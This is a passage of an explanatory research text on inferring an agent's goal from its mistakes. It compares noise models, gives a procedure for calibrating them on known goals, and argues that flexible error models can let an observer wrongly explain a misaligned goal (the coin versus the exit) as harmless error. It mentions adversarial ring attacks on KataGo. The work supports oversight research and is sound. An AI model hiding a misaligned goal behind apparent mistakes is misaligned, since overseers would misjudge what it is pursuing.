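| An agent repeats its own mistakes, and other agents make different ones | Boltzmann policy distribution | Simulated agents and people |
| One simple rule explains mistakes in many states | Short programs with lapses | Hand-written programs, people and language-model agents |
| Mistakes occur where the best action is hard to find, and more search removes them | Latent inference budget | Simulated agents and people |
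| Mistakes would be correct on the agent's own map or value estimates | Optimal choice under mistaken beliefs | Simulated agents and people |
| Mistakes follow the preferences of the model before fine-tuning | The KL-regularized optimum | A mathematical result about fully trained models |
| Mistakes are regular but have no known form | A model learned from examples | Simulated agents only |
| Comparable networks make the same mistakes after the same training | Networks trained on each candidate goal | None yet |

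### A procedure for checking the noise model

1. **Measure errors where the goal is known.** Choose tasks with a computable optimal policy, and record each value gap and what the agent does on repeated visits. Researchers can often read a network's action probabilities directly. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes how to fit β in that case: choose the value that minimizes KL(π‖π_β), where π is the real policy and π_β is the model's policy for the known reward. Since there is only one number to adjust, the search is easy. The goal does have to be right, because assuming the wrong preferences also distorts the estimate of skill, as *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* found.

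2. **Test the modal action.** In close cases this takes many repetitions, since 60 left turns out of 100 are only just distinguishable from an even split. If the modal action is wrong in some states, letting β vary will not help as long as it stays positive, and neither will adding lapses. The observer needs a model with habits, limited planning or mistaken beliefs.

3. **Compare the models on held-out states.** Fit each model to some states and score the probability it gives to behavior in others. Score whole sequences of visits as well as single actions. In the example with 20 exit-seeking networks, a model with independent errors and one with fixed habits both predict a left turn 15% of the time on the first visit, for an average log loss of 0.42. Over ten visits, the loss grows to 4.2 for independent errors but stays at 0.42 for habits. If the model is meant to cover new networks or new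 kinds of task, hold those out too.

4. **See whether the inferred goal changes with the model.** Start with known goals that played no part in the fitting, and check that each model recovers them. Then infer the unknown goal under every model that survived. If they agree, the choice of noise model matters little. If temperature noise favors the coin and a model with habits favors the exit, the data have not settled the question, and the next step is an environment where the two explanations predict different actions.

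Bajgar and colleagues note that most current Bayesian methods require the designer to specify β. Bajgar and colleagues leave estimating β and the goal together to future work.

### Can a flexible noise model excuse any behavior?

A skeptic could object that an observer with enough kinds of error to choose from can attribute a preferred goal to the agent whatever it does. The observer could explain taking the coin as a habit and taking it somewhere else as the result of a false belief. This matters most when the observer would like the agent to be harmless and mistaken.

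The objection is right about models fitted to the same behavior they are supposed to explain. Shah and colleagues trained one such planner from scratch, with no known rewards and no push toward optimal behavior. In new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves with 72% accuracy, compared with 62% for the planner learned from known rewards. Yet planning for the rewards inferred with it obtained 3% of the maximum reward, because the planner and inferred rewards together reproduced the behavior even though the rewards were wrong. The procedure therefore has to check that the model recovers known goals as well as predicts held-out behavior.

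If the observer uses probabilities consistently, a noise model that is too flexible can make behavior uninformative about the goal. Suppose a model treats every possible pattern of left and right turns at 100 junctions as equally likely, whatever the goal. Each pattern then has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ under both the exit goal and the coin goal, so seeing one gives the observer no reason to change the prior. A model that makes habits possible but uncommon avoids this problem, because an explanation becomes less probable with each unrelated habit it requires.

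Fixing the noise model before looking at the disputed behavior removes most of the observer's remaining freedom in how to explain it. The observer can use only the kinds and rates of error that appeared on known goals, and can't invent a habit for each awkward action. These explanations also make predictions, and an explanation should be rejected if its prediction fails. A habit should persist when the coin moves, a planning error should become rarer with more search, and a false belief should show up in the agent's value estimates.

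Choosing a rigid noise model can hurt results. In tests by Shah and colleagues, assuming temperature noise led to worse rewards on average than learning the errors from known tasks.

The objection still partly holds when the agent's situation differs from the tasks used for calibration. No one would have predicted KataGo's losses to ring attacks from its error rates in ordinary Go games. An observer who sees a new kind of mistake in such a situation has to allow for errors that never appeared in calibration, and must judge how much to allow because past behavior can't determine it.
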